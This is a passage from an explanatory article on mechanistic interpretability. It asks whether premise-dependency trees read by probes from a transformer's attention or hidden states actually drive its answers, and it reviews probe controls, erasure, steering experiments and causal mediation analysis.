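# Testing whether premise dependencies read from a transformer's internals drive its answers

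## Premises, proof trees and the limits of reading them from a model

Language models often have to answer a question from several statements in a prompt, none of which contains the answer by itself. The inference from these statements to the answer forms a tree, with the statements at the leaves and the answer at the root. Researchers can now recover such trees from inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reads them from attention patterns, and *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) reads them from hidden states. Both use probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property from a model's internal states. Testing whether the model uses the tree to reach its answer requires a different kind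 of experiment, in which researchers change something along one branch and see whether the answer changes too.

### A five-premise problem

A premise is a fact or rule in the prompt that can support a conclusion. Take a prompt with five of them:

- P1: A is true.
- P2: A implies B.
- P3: B implies C.
- P4: D is true.
- P5: D implies E.

The question is whether C is true. P1 and P2 together imply B, and B and P3 together imply C, so the answer is yes. B is an intermediate conclusion because it follows from premises and the proof uses it to derive the answer. The gold tree is the correct proof, drawn with an edge from each statement to the conclusion it supports.

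```
P1  A is true    ───┐
                    ├──>  B is true  ───┐
P2  A implies B  ───┘                   ├──>  C is true
P3  B implies C  ───────────────────────┘

P4  D is true    (distractor)
P5  D implies E  (distractor)
```

The gold tree has four edges and leaves out the distractors, P4 and P5. These two premises yield E by the same kind of step that yields B, but C does not depend on E, and the proof still holds without them.

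The sentence "B is true" does not appear in the prompt. The letter B occurs in P2 and P3, but a model that follows the gold tree has to derive that B is true and store that fact somewhere. A model can also easily get this answer right without the proof, by outputting "true" whenever the letter in question appears to the right of "implies", which requires neither P1 nor P2.

### How a transformer carries premises to an answer

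A decoder transformer, the variety that generates text from left to right, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position. The network assigns a vector to every position and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at a position is its residual stream, and layers add to it rather than replace it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and with the normalisation steps left out, layer ℓ computes

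h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the original token vector plus everything earlier components have written. Unless a later component cancels it, a trace of P4 can stay in the stream up to the last layer, even if nothing uses it.

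The attention module consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector q at each position and compares it with a key vector k from every position the head can see. The comparison gives the weight that position t places on position t′:

A(t, t′) = softmax over t′ of (q(t) · k(t′) / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at t a mixture of what it took from the other positions, in proportion to these weights. People say that t "attends to" t′ when the weight is large.

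In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the residual stream at P1 cannot hold anything about P2, which comes later. With the premises in the order above, the model could form B at the tokens of P2 at the earliest, and C at the tokens of P3. If the prompt lists the premises in reverse, the model can form neither conclusion until it reaches P1 at the end. In both cases, the model produces its answer at the last position, where it turns the final residual stream into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token, including "true" and "false". Information from a premise can reach that position only through attention, either directly or through positions in between.

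A large attention weight between two places in the text does not necessarily correspond to an edge in the proof, because a head can place a large weight on a premise and copy over information that no later component needs. Barez and colleagues cite earlier work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

### Probes and why they need controls

To train a probe, researchers freeze the model, run it on many prompts, store its internal states and label each with the property of interest. The probe learns from some of these examples and takes its test on the rest. The simplest version is linear:

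ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the internal state, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. For a premise tree, the property might be whether one statement directly supports another. Put together, the predictions give the recovered tree: the edges that a probe reads from attention or hidden states without intervening on the model.

High accuracy on such a test may reflect what the probe learned to compute rather than what the model computed. The gold tree is determined by the prompt, so a strong enough probe could work it out from a hidden state that merely preserved the text of P1 to P5.

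This worry predates current models. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised it about grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, a recurrent language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode them, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so most of its accuracy on the real task could come from memorising.

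The same paper also tested probes on dependency trees, in which each word points to the word that governs it grammatically. The probe had to find that governing word. In the control version, each vocabulary item followed one randomly chosen rule in every sentence, pointing to itself, to the first word or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer correctly identified 92.3% of the grammatical edges and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones.

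Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that used ELMo's word vectors but whose context-reading layers were untrained. The same kind of probe still recovered 86.5% of the dependency edges, compared with 92.5% in the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns more broadly that probing, and even causal analysis, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for a tree probe, and Hou and colleagues use one. Zhong and colleagues instead shuffle the labels, among other checks.

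No single control covers everything a probe could exploit, so each control should be designed for the case at hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in their control task, so the best strategy is memorisation and the task bears little resemblance to language. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so the probes could have relied on position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that knowing the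 position no longer helped to tell success from failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control.

In the five-premise problem, if every training prompt lists P1 to P5 in the same order, with the distractors last, a probe can recover the gold tree perfectly from line position alone. The order of the premises must vary across prompts before the recovered tree can be evidence that the model represents the dependencies.

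### Encoded is not the same as used

If the probe passes all of these tests, the property is encoded, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the model's internal state. The property is used only if the model's answer depends on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes this distinction by calling decodability "a property of a reader."

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) was an early demonstration that a probe can recover information that doesn't help with a model's task. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. A probe recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture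 trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When this architecture was trained on the full data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

That experiment shows that a property can be readable when the task gives no reason to use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the property to see what the model would do without it. Their subject was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. A linear probe defines a direction w in the space of hidden states, and the component of a state h along that direction can be subtracted:

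h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Other directions may carry the same information, so the procedure trains a new probe on what remains, subtracts again, and stops when no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the reduced state. Any damage to a state may hurt performance, so the control removes the same number of directions at random. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94% on this version of the task, which was easy because the words were visible.

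| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity label | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

In tests by Elazar and colleagues, a probe predicted phrase boundaries more accurately than dependency labels, but removing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's performance. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the drop in performance after removal.

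The dependency row is less trustworthy than it looks. Random removal alone reduced accuracy to 12.3%, so both the random and the targeted removal took out most of the state. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of three properties, including dependency labels, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. They then tried a gentler method that subtracts only one direction per label. Removing dependency labels this way cut word prediction accuracy to 79.5%, while the matching random removal left it at 94.0%. BERT therefore does seem to use the labels, but much less than the original figures suggested. They did not retest the phrase-boundary result, but that experiment removed only 36 and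 22 directions and the random control barely changed accuracy, so the same criticism applies little to it.

A null result does not prove that the model doesn't use the information. The method erases only what a linear probe can find, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have already used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, can preserve the behaviour. Sometimes the intervention itself fails. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports a check on the steering method that should have changed the model's answers but changed none of 400, and rightly treats the experiment as uninterpretable.

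The gap persists in newer models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model, when it was instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's internal state into thousands of components and ranked these twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false output was to it. Only about 12% of the top components appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared components changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random ones changed it on 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, 12% for shared components against 8.5% for probe-only ones, so the probe-only components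 did have some effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, report a sharper split in very small models.

### If the recovered tree is exactly right

Even if a well-controlled probe returned the gold tree for the five-premise problem, with all four edges and none from P4 or P5, that would not by itself show that the model uses the tree to produce its answer.

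Several different models would give this result. One forms B from P1 and P2, combines it with P3 and answers from the outcome. A second does the same derivation but takes its answer from a head that only checks whether C follows the word "implies", so the derivation doesn't affect the answer. A third derives nothing and only links statements that share a letter. P1 shares A with P2, P2 shares B with P3, and P3 shares C with the question, so a probe can reconstruct the gold tree from these links. All three models answer "true". Their answers could differ if P1 were "A is false", because C could no longer be proved from the premises, but it would still follow "implies" and the statements would still share the same letters.

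The probe is still useful. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal experiments, and a recovered tree is an unusually specific hypothesis. Leaving E aside, this problem has eleven possible edges: one from each premise to B, one from each premise to C, and one from B to C. The recovered tree includes four of them and excludes the other seven. The causal tree consists of the edges that interventions show the answer depends on, and it may agree with the recovered tree on all eleven or on very few.

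## Two probes that recover premise trees, and their own causal checks

Hou and colleagues introduced MechanisticProbe, which probes attention, in December 2023. Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) introduced Reasoning DAG Probing, which probes hidden states, in *From Chains to DAGs*, another version of *LLMs Think with DAGs*. Hou and colleagues also deleted attention heads from a model, and Zhong and colleagues pushed a model's hidden states towards the gold tree. Both interventions changed answers. Neither probe reads edges directly from the model, so how much these results show about the edges depends on how each probe builds its tree.

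### How MechanisticProbe gets from attention to a tree

Hou and colleagues studied GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, both small by current standards. Even so, a prompt of 100 tokens gives LLaMA millions of attention weights, and a probe that took them all as input might learn to solve the task itself. For LLaMA they therefore reduced the weights in four steps:

1. Keep only the attention from the question to the statements in the prompt.
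2. For each statement, average over its tokens, then take the largest value over the question's tokens.
3. Average over all heads in a layer.
4. Drop the layers whose attention the model can lose with little damage to its accuracy.

In the notation used earlier, with A now indexed by layer ℓ and head h, statement i receives one number per remaining layer:

a(ℓ, i) = mean over heads h of [ max over t in the question of ( mean over t′ in statement i of Aℓ,h(t, t′) ) ]

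(The paper's formula also takes the maximum over the statement's tokens, but its text and figure describe the average.) When LLaMA had four solved examples in its prompt, 13 of its 32 layers could be removed, which left 19 numbers per statement.

This pooling discards all attention between statements. In the five-premise problem, a model that forms B at the tokens of P2 has to attend from P2 back to P1, but MechanisticProbe never receives that attention weight. Its input contains only the strength of the question's attention to each premise at each layer.

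From these numbers the probe infers the tree G in two stages. Writing V for the set of statements that belong to the tree,

P(G | A) = P(V | A) · P(G | V, A)

The first classifier labels each statement useful or useless. The second predicts the height of each useful statement in the tree. In the trees that Hou and colleagues used, no height above zero has more than one node, so the heights determine the edges. Both classifiers use k-nearest neighbours, which labels a new case based on the most similar stored cases. This method has no weights to train, so it is less able than a neural network to learn the task itself.

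Hou and colleagues then compared each classifier with the same classifier applied to a copy of the model with random weights:

S_P1 = [F1(V | A) − F1(V | A_rand)] / [1 − F1(V | A_rand)]

S_P2 = [F1(G | V, A) − F1(G | V, A_rand)] / [1 − F1(G | V, A_rand)]

F1 is the classifier's accuracy measure, averaged over the classes so that rare and common classes count equally. A_rand is the pooled attention of the random copy. A score of 0 means that training the language model added nothing the probe could use, and 1 means perfect recovery.

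### LLaMA on ProofWriter

ProofWriter is a dataset of short theories, made of facts and rules in plain English, with true-or-false questions and annotated proofs. Hou and colleagues kept only problems with a tree of depth at most 1, about 70% of the data, because deeper problems often have more than one valid tree. In their example, Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model could first derive that Erin is rough, or it could merge the two rules into "cold people are white" and apply the result to Erin. P1, P2 and P3 have this form, so Hou and colleagues would have excluded the five-premise problem.

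Restricting the test to depths 0 and 1 is reasonable, but it excludes the more interesting problems, which require an intermediate conclusion. A depth-0 problem needs only one statement from the prompt, and in a depth-1 problem a single rule leads from the facts to the answer. We therefore can't determine from the ProofWriter scores whether LLaMA derives and stores an intermediate conclusion like B.

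The table gives the scores at depth 1, multiplied by 100, for prompts of 4 to 24 statements. "Four-shot" is the original LLaMA with four solved examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned LLaMA received further training on the task and answered every question correctly at every length.

| Statements | Four-shot accuracy (%) | Four-shot S_P1 | Four-shot S_P2 | Fine-tuned S_P1 | Fine-tuned S_P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
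| 4 | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 | 48.1 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.4 | 83.8 | 40.1 | 96.4 |
| 12 | 90.5 | 26.2 | 77.6 | 32.7 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 77.9 | 21.1 | 89.3 |
| 20 | 88.4 | 11.1 | 80.0 | 15.8 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 | 17.3 | 94.4 |

With 24 statements, the probe can barely identify which ones the fine-tuned model needs, with an F1 of 57.3 against 48.4 for the random copy. Yet the model always answers correctly. It may pick out the premises with a few specialised heads whose signal disappears in the average, or through the attention between statements that the pooling discards. It may also have found a shortcut, and the F1 score can't distinguish between these explanations.

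The opposite happens on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice school science exam questions. At depth 1, the probe identifies the useful statements almost perfectly (S_P1 of 97.5), but LLaMA answers only 56% of the questions correctly. A readable premise set is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

S_P2 stays high on ProofWriter, but the score may reflect the difference between facts and rules rather than proof structure. Judging by the paper's example, the statement at height 0 is a fact and the one at height 1 is a rule. Facts and rules are worded differently ("Erin is cold" against "If someone is cold then they are rough"), and a trained model may well attend to them differently whether or not it is building a proof. The random copy does not control for this, because it has never learned to treat the two kinds of sentence differently.

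Hou and colleagues also ran the probe on successively more layers. S_P1 levelled off by layer 2, while S_P2 kept rising until the middle layers. This pattern fits a model that first selects premises and then determines how to use them, but it also fits one that distinguishes rules from facts a little later than it finds the relevant names.

### Removing heads from GPT-2

Hou and colleagues recognised that the model might encode the tree without using it, and designed what they call a causal analysis. They ran it only on GPT-2, and on a different task, in which the model received 16 numbers in random order and had to output the k-th smallest. The tree for this task has the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as its root, so following it means selecting the k smallest numbers and then picking the largest of those.

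They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8. Each copy answered correctly at least 91% of the time, with S_P1 between 77 and 94 and S_P2 between 88 and 98. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 never answered correctly, and its S_P1 was at most 26.

To decide which heads to remove, they computed the entropy of each head's average attention,

H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

once with the numbers sorted by size and once in their order of appearance. A head with low size entropy concentrates on numbers of a particular rank, such as the third smallest, wherever they stand in the list. A head with low position entropy concentrates on particular places, whatever number is there. They then removed heads in order, lowest entropy first. Removing 10% of heads by size entropy sharply reduced accuracy. Removing 40% by position entropy made little difference, and for k = 1 the model still did well after losing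 90%.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 relies on the heads that track size. Hou and colleagues go further and conclude that the model reasons by following the tree. They argue that MechanisticProbe depends on these heads, so removing them would change the probing scores along with the accuracy. But they report no probing scores for the pruned models, so they are assuming that the scores would change.

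A bigger problem is that accuracy would collapse whether or not the model had first selected the k − 1 smaller numbers. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to respond to size, and a head that attends only to the answer and copies it to the output has the lowest possible size entropy, so it is among the first the procedure removes. Testing the tree would mean removing the heads that attend to the smaller numbers, keeping those that attend to the answer, and checking whether the model starts to pick the wrong rank. The layer-by-layer scores give the two-step account some support, since S_P1 is high from the early layers and S_P2 only from about layer 10, but this is evidence about the order of the steps, not about whether the second depends on the first.

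### What stands in for an intervention on ProofWriter

For LLaMA, Hou and colleagues relied mainly on correlation. They drew a random batch of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems, computed the model's accuracy and both scores on the batch, and repeated this 2,048 times. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with S_P1 and 0.71 with S_P2.

The second figure describes batches rather than individual answers, and some feature of the problems could raise both quantities together. Prompt length is an obvious candidate, since accuracy and S_P2 are both higher on short prompts, but it probably isn't the full explanation. Length affects S_P1 even more strongly, so it should also have made S_P1 and S_P2 correlate, and their correlation was essentially zero. Other features of the problems, such as how familiar a rule's wording is, remain possible explanations.

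The last experiment comes closer to an intervention. In each problem, Hou and colleagues negated one useless statement by wrapping it in "That ... is false", which left the correct answer unchanged. LLaMA's accuracy fell by around 10% on problems where S_P2 was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where S_P2 was high.

In the five-premise problem, this is like changing P4 and checking that the answer about C stays the same. It tests whether the distractors are irrelevant, as the recovered tree implies, and this holds better where the probe reads the heights well. A rise of 4% is still an effect, though, from a statement that should have none. The experiment did not include the complementary change, negating a statement inside the tree to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Without that test, the robustness result is weak evidence that the model uses the tree, because a model that ignored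 every premise would also be unaffected by changes to the useless ones.

### How Reasoning DAG Probing builds a graph

Zhong and colleagues allow for deeper proofs, which they represent as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). A DAG is like a proof tree except that one statement can support several conclusions. In one of their ProofWriter examples, Fiona is cold, and cold people are green. Being green makes her young, being green and young makes her smart, being smart makes her red, and being green and red makes her nice. "Fiona is green" thus supports three conclusions. Facts and conclusions are nodes in the graph, while rules appear only as the edges between them.

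To get a hidden state for a node, they give the model the full theory followed by that node's sentence, and average the states over the tokens of the sentence. The result is a vector z for each node, from which three probes predict:

- the depth of node v, as w · z_v
- the distance between nodes u and v, as w · |z_u − z_v|
- the probability that an edge joins u and v, as σ(w · |z_u − z_v|)

Each probe has its own vector w and no other parameters. The function σ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the bars mean the absolute difference, coordinate by coordinate. A statement's depth is the number of steps in the longest route from it to the answer. "Fiona is green" leads directly to "Fiona is nice", but it also leads there through young, smart and red, so its depth is four.

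A simple procedure then draws the graph, pointing every possible edge from the shallower node to the deeper one. It gives each node except the predicted answer its most probable outgoing edge, then adds an edge between any other pair whose predicted distance is below one cut-off and whose edge probability is above another. Zhong and colleagues chose both cut-offs on separate development problems.

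They applied this mainly to Qwen3, a family of open models. In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best in the middle layers. They measure the quality of the reconstructed graphs with edge F1, a score that balances missed edges against invented ones, and report it only in plots. Edge F1 also peaks in the middle layers, and invented edges outnumber missed ones throughout. In the one problem they follow in detail, the graph at layer 22 contains five of the six gold edges and few false ones. By layer 28, the longest gold edge has disappeared and several false edges have returned.

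The probes did considerably worse in a baseline where the model's input left out the theory and contained only the node's sentence. Probes that used word counts instead of hidden states did worse still, and shuffling the labels brought the depth and distance correlations close to zero. So the probes depend on how the model represents the sentence in the context of the theory.

Two features of the design still make the graph easier to recover than it sounds. First, the nodes all come from the gold proof, so the probe is never tested on whether a distractor belongs in the graph. Second, the input states the intermediate conclusions, so the model does not have to derive them. In the five-premise problem, the probe would receive "B is true" but not D or E. A high score would show that the model can relate B to A and C when all three are stated, but not that it derives B on the way to C.

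The edges also follow largely from the depths. In the test problems, 5,425 of the 6,026 node pairs one level apart (90%) have an edge, compared with about 11% of pairs two levels apart and 8% of pairs five levels apart. Someone who knew only the gold depths could join every pair one level apart and recover 82% of the gold edges among pairs up to five levels apart, with 90% of the joined pairs correct. A model whose hidden states recorded only how far along each statement comes in the proof, and no individual dependencies, could therefore yield a convincing graph.

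### Steering towards the gold graph

Zhong and colleagues also probed the models while they were writing out their reasoning. They read the hidden states wherever the model mentioned a node, and tracked how well the graph could be reconstructed as the text grew. Models whose graphs were easier to recover answered more problems correctly. This is again a correlation, and one version of the paper reports that the probe scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially.

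The steering experiment, in Qwen3-4B, is the real intervention. It pauses the model after a set number of generated tokens and finds the latest mention of each node of the gold graph. At layer 21 it then adds a small change to the hidden states H at those mentions. The change is one step in the direction that most reduces the probes' combined error L, measured against the gold graph, with the three probes weighted equally:

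ΔH = −ε ‖H‖ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to H, and ε limits the size of the change to a fraction of the size of H. The model then reprocesses the prompt and its output so far with this change applied, so that the change can affect all later layers and positions, and continues generating. Some runs repeat the procedure at several points in the text.

Without steering, the model answered 47 of 363 problems correctly. Three versions of steering raised this to 63, 71 and 73. Steering had almost no effect on problems the model had originally answered correctly.

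The best version added 26 correct answers, about 7 percentage points. Because the direction came from the probes, the result suggests that the structure they read has some bearing on the answer. That inference holds only if a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction has less effect, and Zhong and colleagues report no control that tests this.

This omission is serious because arbitrary pushes can also affect answers. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied hidden states from written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer an arithmetic problem directly. They then replaced each copy that had produced the right answer with a random vector of the same length. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of cases. This figure does not carry over to the steering result, because overwriting a whole state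 is a more drastic change than a push of limited size, but it shows that a disturbance with no content can produce correct answers.

Random noise may even produce the pattern that Zhong and colleagues observed with steering, correcting some wrong answers and leaving most right ones unchanged. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that adding random noise to a model's activations noticeably changed how often it wrote "Wait". The text stayed coherent, and the model seemed more likely to recheck its steps, which could produce this pattern.

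*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) includes the missing control, a random direction, in a steering experiment on stories. The random direction lowered the share of the outcome labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. Directions taken from a probe had clearly larger effects. Relative to the random direction, they moved the share by +23.7 and −17.8 points at the lower strength, and by +33.9 and −24.9 at the higher. The study used only one random direction, and several would be better because some directions disturb a model more than others.

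Even if the premise-graph experiment passed this test, the gold graph would still contain information that the model may not have had. Working out which statements support which conclusions is most of the work of solving the problem, so steering towards the gold graph supplies part of the solution. Even the choice of where to steer provides information, because it targets the statements in the proof and not the distractors. An improvement would therefore show that the model can use a graph it is given, but not whether it uses its own graph without steering.

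Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, had already avoided this problem for grammar. They too steered hidden states by following the gradient of a probe for tree depth or distance, but they used sentences with two valid structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling", the missing word is "were" if both the boy and the dog were falling, and "was" if only the dog was. They steered the model towards each structure and checked whether its choice of word changed to match. Since neither structure is the single right answer, steering towards one does not give the answer away.

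The predictions of BERT, the word-predicting model from the earlier erasure experiments, shifted with the structure. A version of BERT trained to answer questions did not respond in the same way, although probes recovered grammatical structure from it very well. Because the method can return a negative result, its positive results are more informative.

A comparable test for premises would steer the model on the same problem towards a correct graph and, with equal strength, towards an incorrect graph with the same nodes. If the model relies on the graph, steering it towards the incorrect one should make it answer wrongly more often, including on problems that it normally gets right. In the published experiment, almost nothing changed on those problems, but this result is hard to interpret because the model may already have had the graph it was steered towards.

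None of these controls would isolate a single edge. The steering step adjusts depths, distances and edges for every mentioned node at once, so the extra correct answers might come from the link between B and C, or merely from marking C as the last step. The same probes are also hard to use more selectively, because the score for the edge from A to B depends on |z_A − z_B| and the score for the edge from B to C depends on |z_B − z_C|, so changing z_B will usually alter both. Even a change that moved only one score would still act on the whole state at B, which can influence the answer by every route that starts there. The test would then measure the total effect of that state, but a claim about an edge needs the direct effect along one connection.

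## Turning a recovered edge into a testable prediction

Suppose a probe recovers the edge from P1 to B in the five-premise problem. To test whether the edge is real, researchers first have to decide what it means for the model. It could mean any of these:

- The answer depends on P1.
- The model's state for B depends on P1.
- The answer depends on P1 only through B.

If a model derives B but answers by checking whether C appears after the word "implies", its state for B depends on P1 but its answer does not. If a model sends P1, P2 and P3 separately to the last position and combines them there, its answer depends on P1 but not through B. The strongest claim is that the answer depends on P1 only through B, which must be true if the model follows the tree.

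### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis gives these claims a mathematical form. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease directly and also indirectly, through aspirin, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the same analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

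For the edge from P1 to B, the mediator is M, the internal state that supposedly carries B. Let p be the original prompt and p′ the same prompt with P1 changed to "A is false". Assume that the model answers "false" whenever it cannot prove C. Y(p) is the logit difference on prompt p, meaning the model's raw score for "true" minus its raw score for "false". M(p) is the value of the state in that run. Y(p′, M(p)) is the logit difference when the model reads p′ but researchers overwrite M with its value from the run on p. Then:

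Total effect: TE = Y(p′) − Y(p)

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(p′, M(p)) − Y(p)

Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(p, M(p′)) − Y(p)

The direct effect covers every route from P1 to the answer that avoids M. These routes form one edge in the premise graph but may involve thousands of connections in the network. If the answer depends on P1 only through B, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect.

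In one example from Vig and colleagues, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measure effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is about 93. The same replacement raises the logit difference between "he" and "she", which is the logarithm of the ratio, by about 4.6. Effect sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same scale.

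Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear models, but they need not in a transformer, which is nonlinear. Suppose a model has two routes from P1 to the answer, one through B and one around it, and Y is +4 if either route supports C and −4 otherwise. Changing P1 has a total effect of −8, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero, because each measurement changes only one route and the other still supports C. If Y is +4 only when both routes support C, each effect is −8 and they sum to −16. Vig and colleagues found that the sum came close to the total in their gender-bias experiments. A close match is less likely in logic problems, where a conclusion usually needs several premises at once.

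Two other sums are always exact, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) sets out:

TE = [Y(p′) − Y(p′, M(p))] + [Y(p′, M(p)) − Y(p)]

TE = [Y(p′) − Y(p, M(p′))] + [Y(p, M(p′)) − Y(p)]

The right-hand brackets are the natural direct and natural indirect effects, and the left-hand brackets are the total indirect and total direct effects. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the left-hand versions but call them simply "indirect" and "direct". In the model where either route is enough, the indirect effect is 0 by Pearl's definition and −8 by theirs. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out a similar mismatch with Vig and colleagues, so it helps to check which run a paper starts from before interpreting its numbers.

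A natural direct effect of zero does not prove that there is no direct edge. In the formal definition that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use, X is a parent of Y if changing X changes Y under at least one setting of all the other variables. Pearl's controlled direct effect fits this definition, because it holds the mediator at a value m that the researcher chooses:

CDE(m) = Y(p′, m) − Y(p, m)

Pearl describes a drug that works only alongside aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. With aspirin held at a normal dose, the drug works. So one nonzero result is enough to establish an edge, but ruling out an edge requires testing under every relevant setting.

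### Necessity and sufficiency

People often say that a premise is necessary or sufficient for an answer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define both as probabilities. Let x mean that P1 is intact and y that the model answers "true", with x′ and y′ for their opposites. A subscript marks what the answer would be under an intervention:

Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

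Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(yₓ | x′, y′)

PN is the chance that removing P1 would stop the model from answering "true", given that P1 is present and the answer is "true". PS is the chance that adding P1 would produce "true", given that P1 is missing and the answer is "false". These quantities are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But researchers can run a language model on the same prompt with and without P1 and count how often the answer changes.

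Suppose a model reads 100 pairs of prompts. It answers "true" on 60 pairs only when P1 is intact, "true" on 30 either way, and "false" on 10 either way. PN is 60/90, or 67%, and PS is 60/70, or 86%. The 30 pairs answered "true" either way lower only PN, and a shortcut or a second route is most likely in those pairs. PS also depends on the rest of the prompt, since P1 is never sufficient for C without P2 and P3.

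The same distinction applies to internal states. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines noising as inserting a state from the altered prompt into the original run, and denoising as the reverse. Noising tests whether the state is necessary to maintain the answer, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In the notation above, noising measures the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. *A Implies B* (2024) tests whether a set of attention heads is necessary by patching those heads, and whether it is sufficient by patching everything else.

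Noising and denoising can give different results. If an output needs two components, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. If one component is enough, denoising either one restores the output, while noising only one leaves it intact. B needs both P1 and P2, so if the altered prompt changes both, restoring P1 alone will have no effect, even on a model that follows the gold tree perfectly. Changing one premise at a time avoids this problem.

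### Swapping a state and predicting the result

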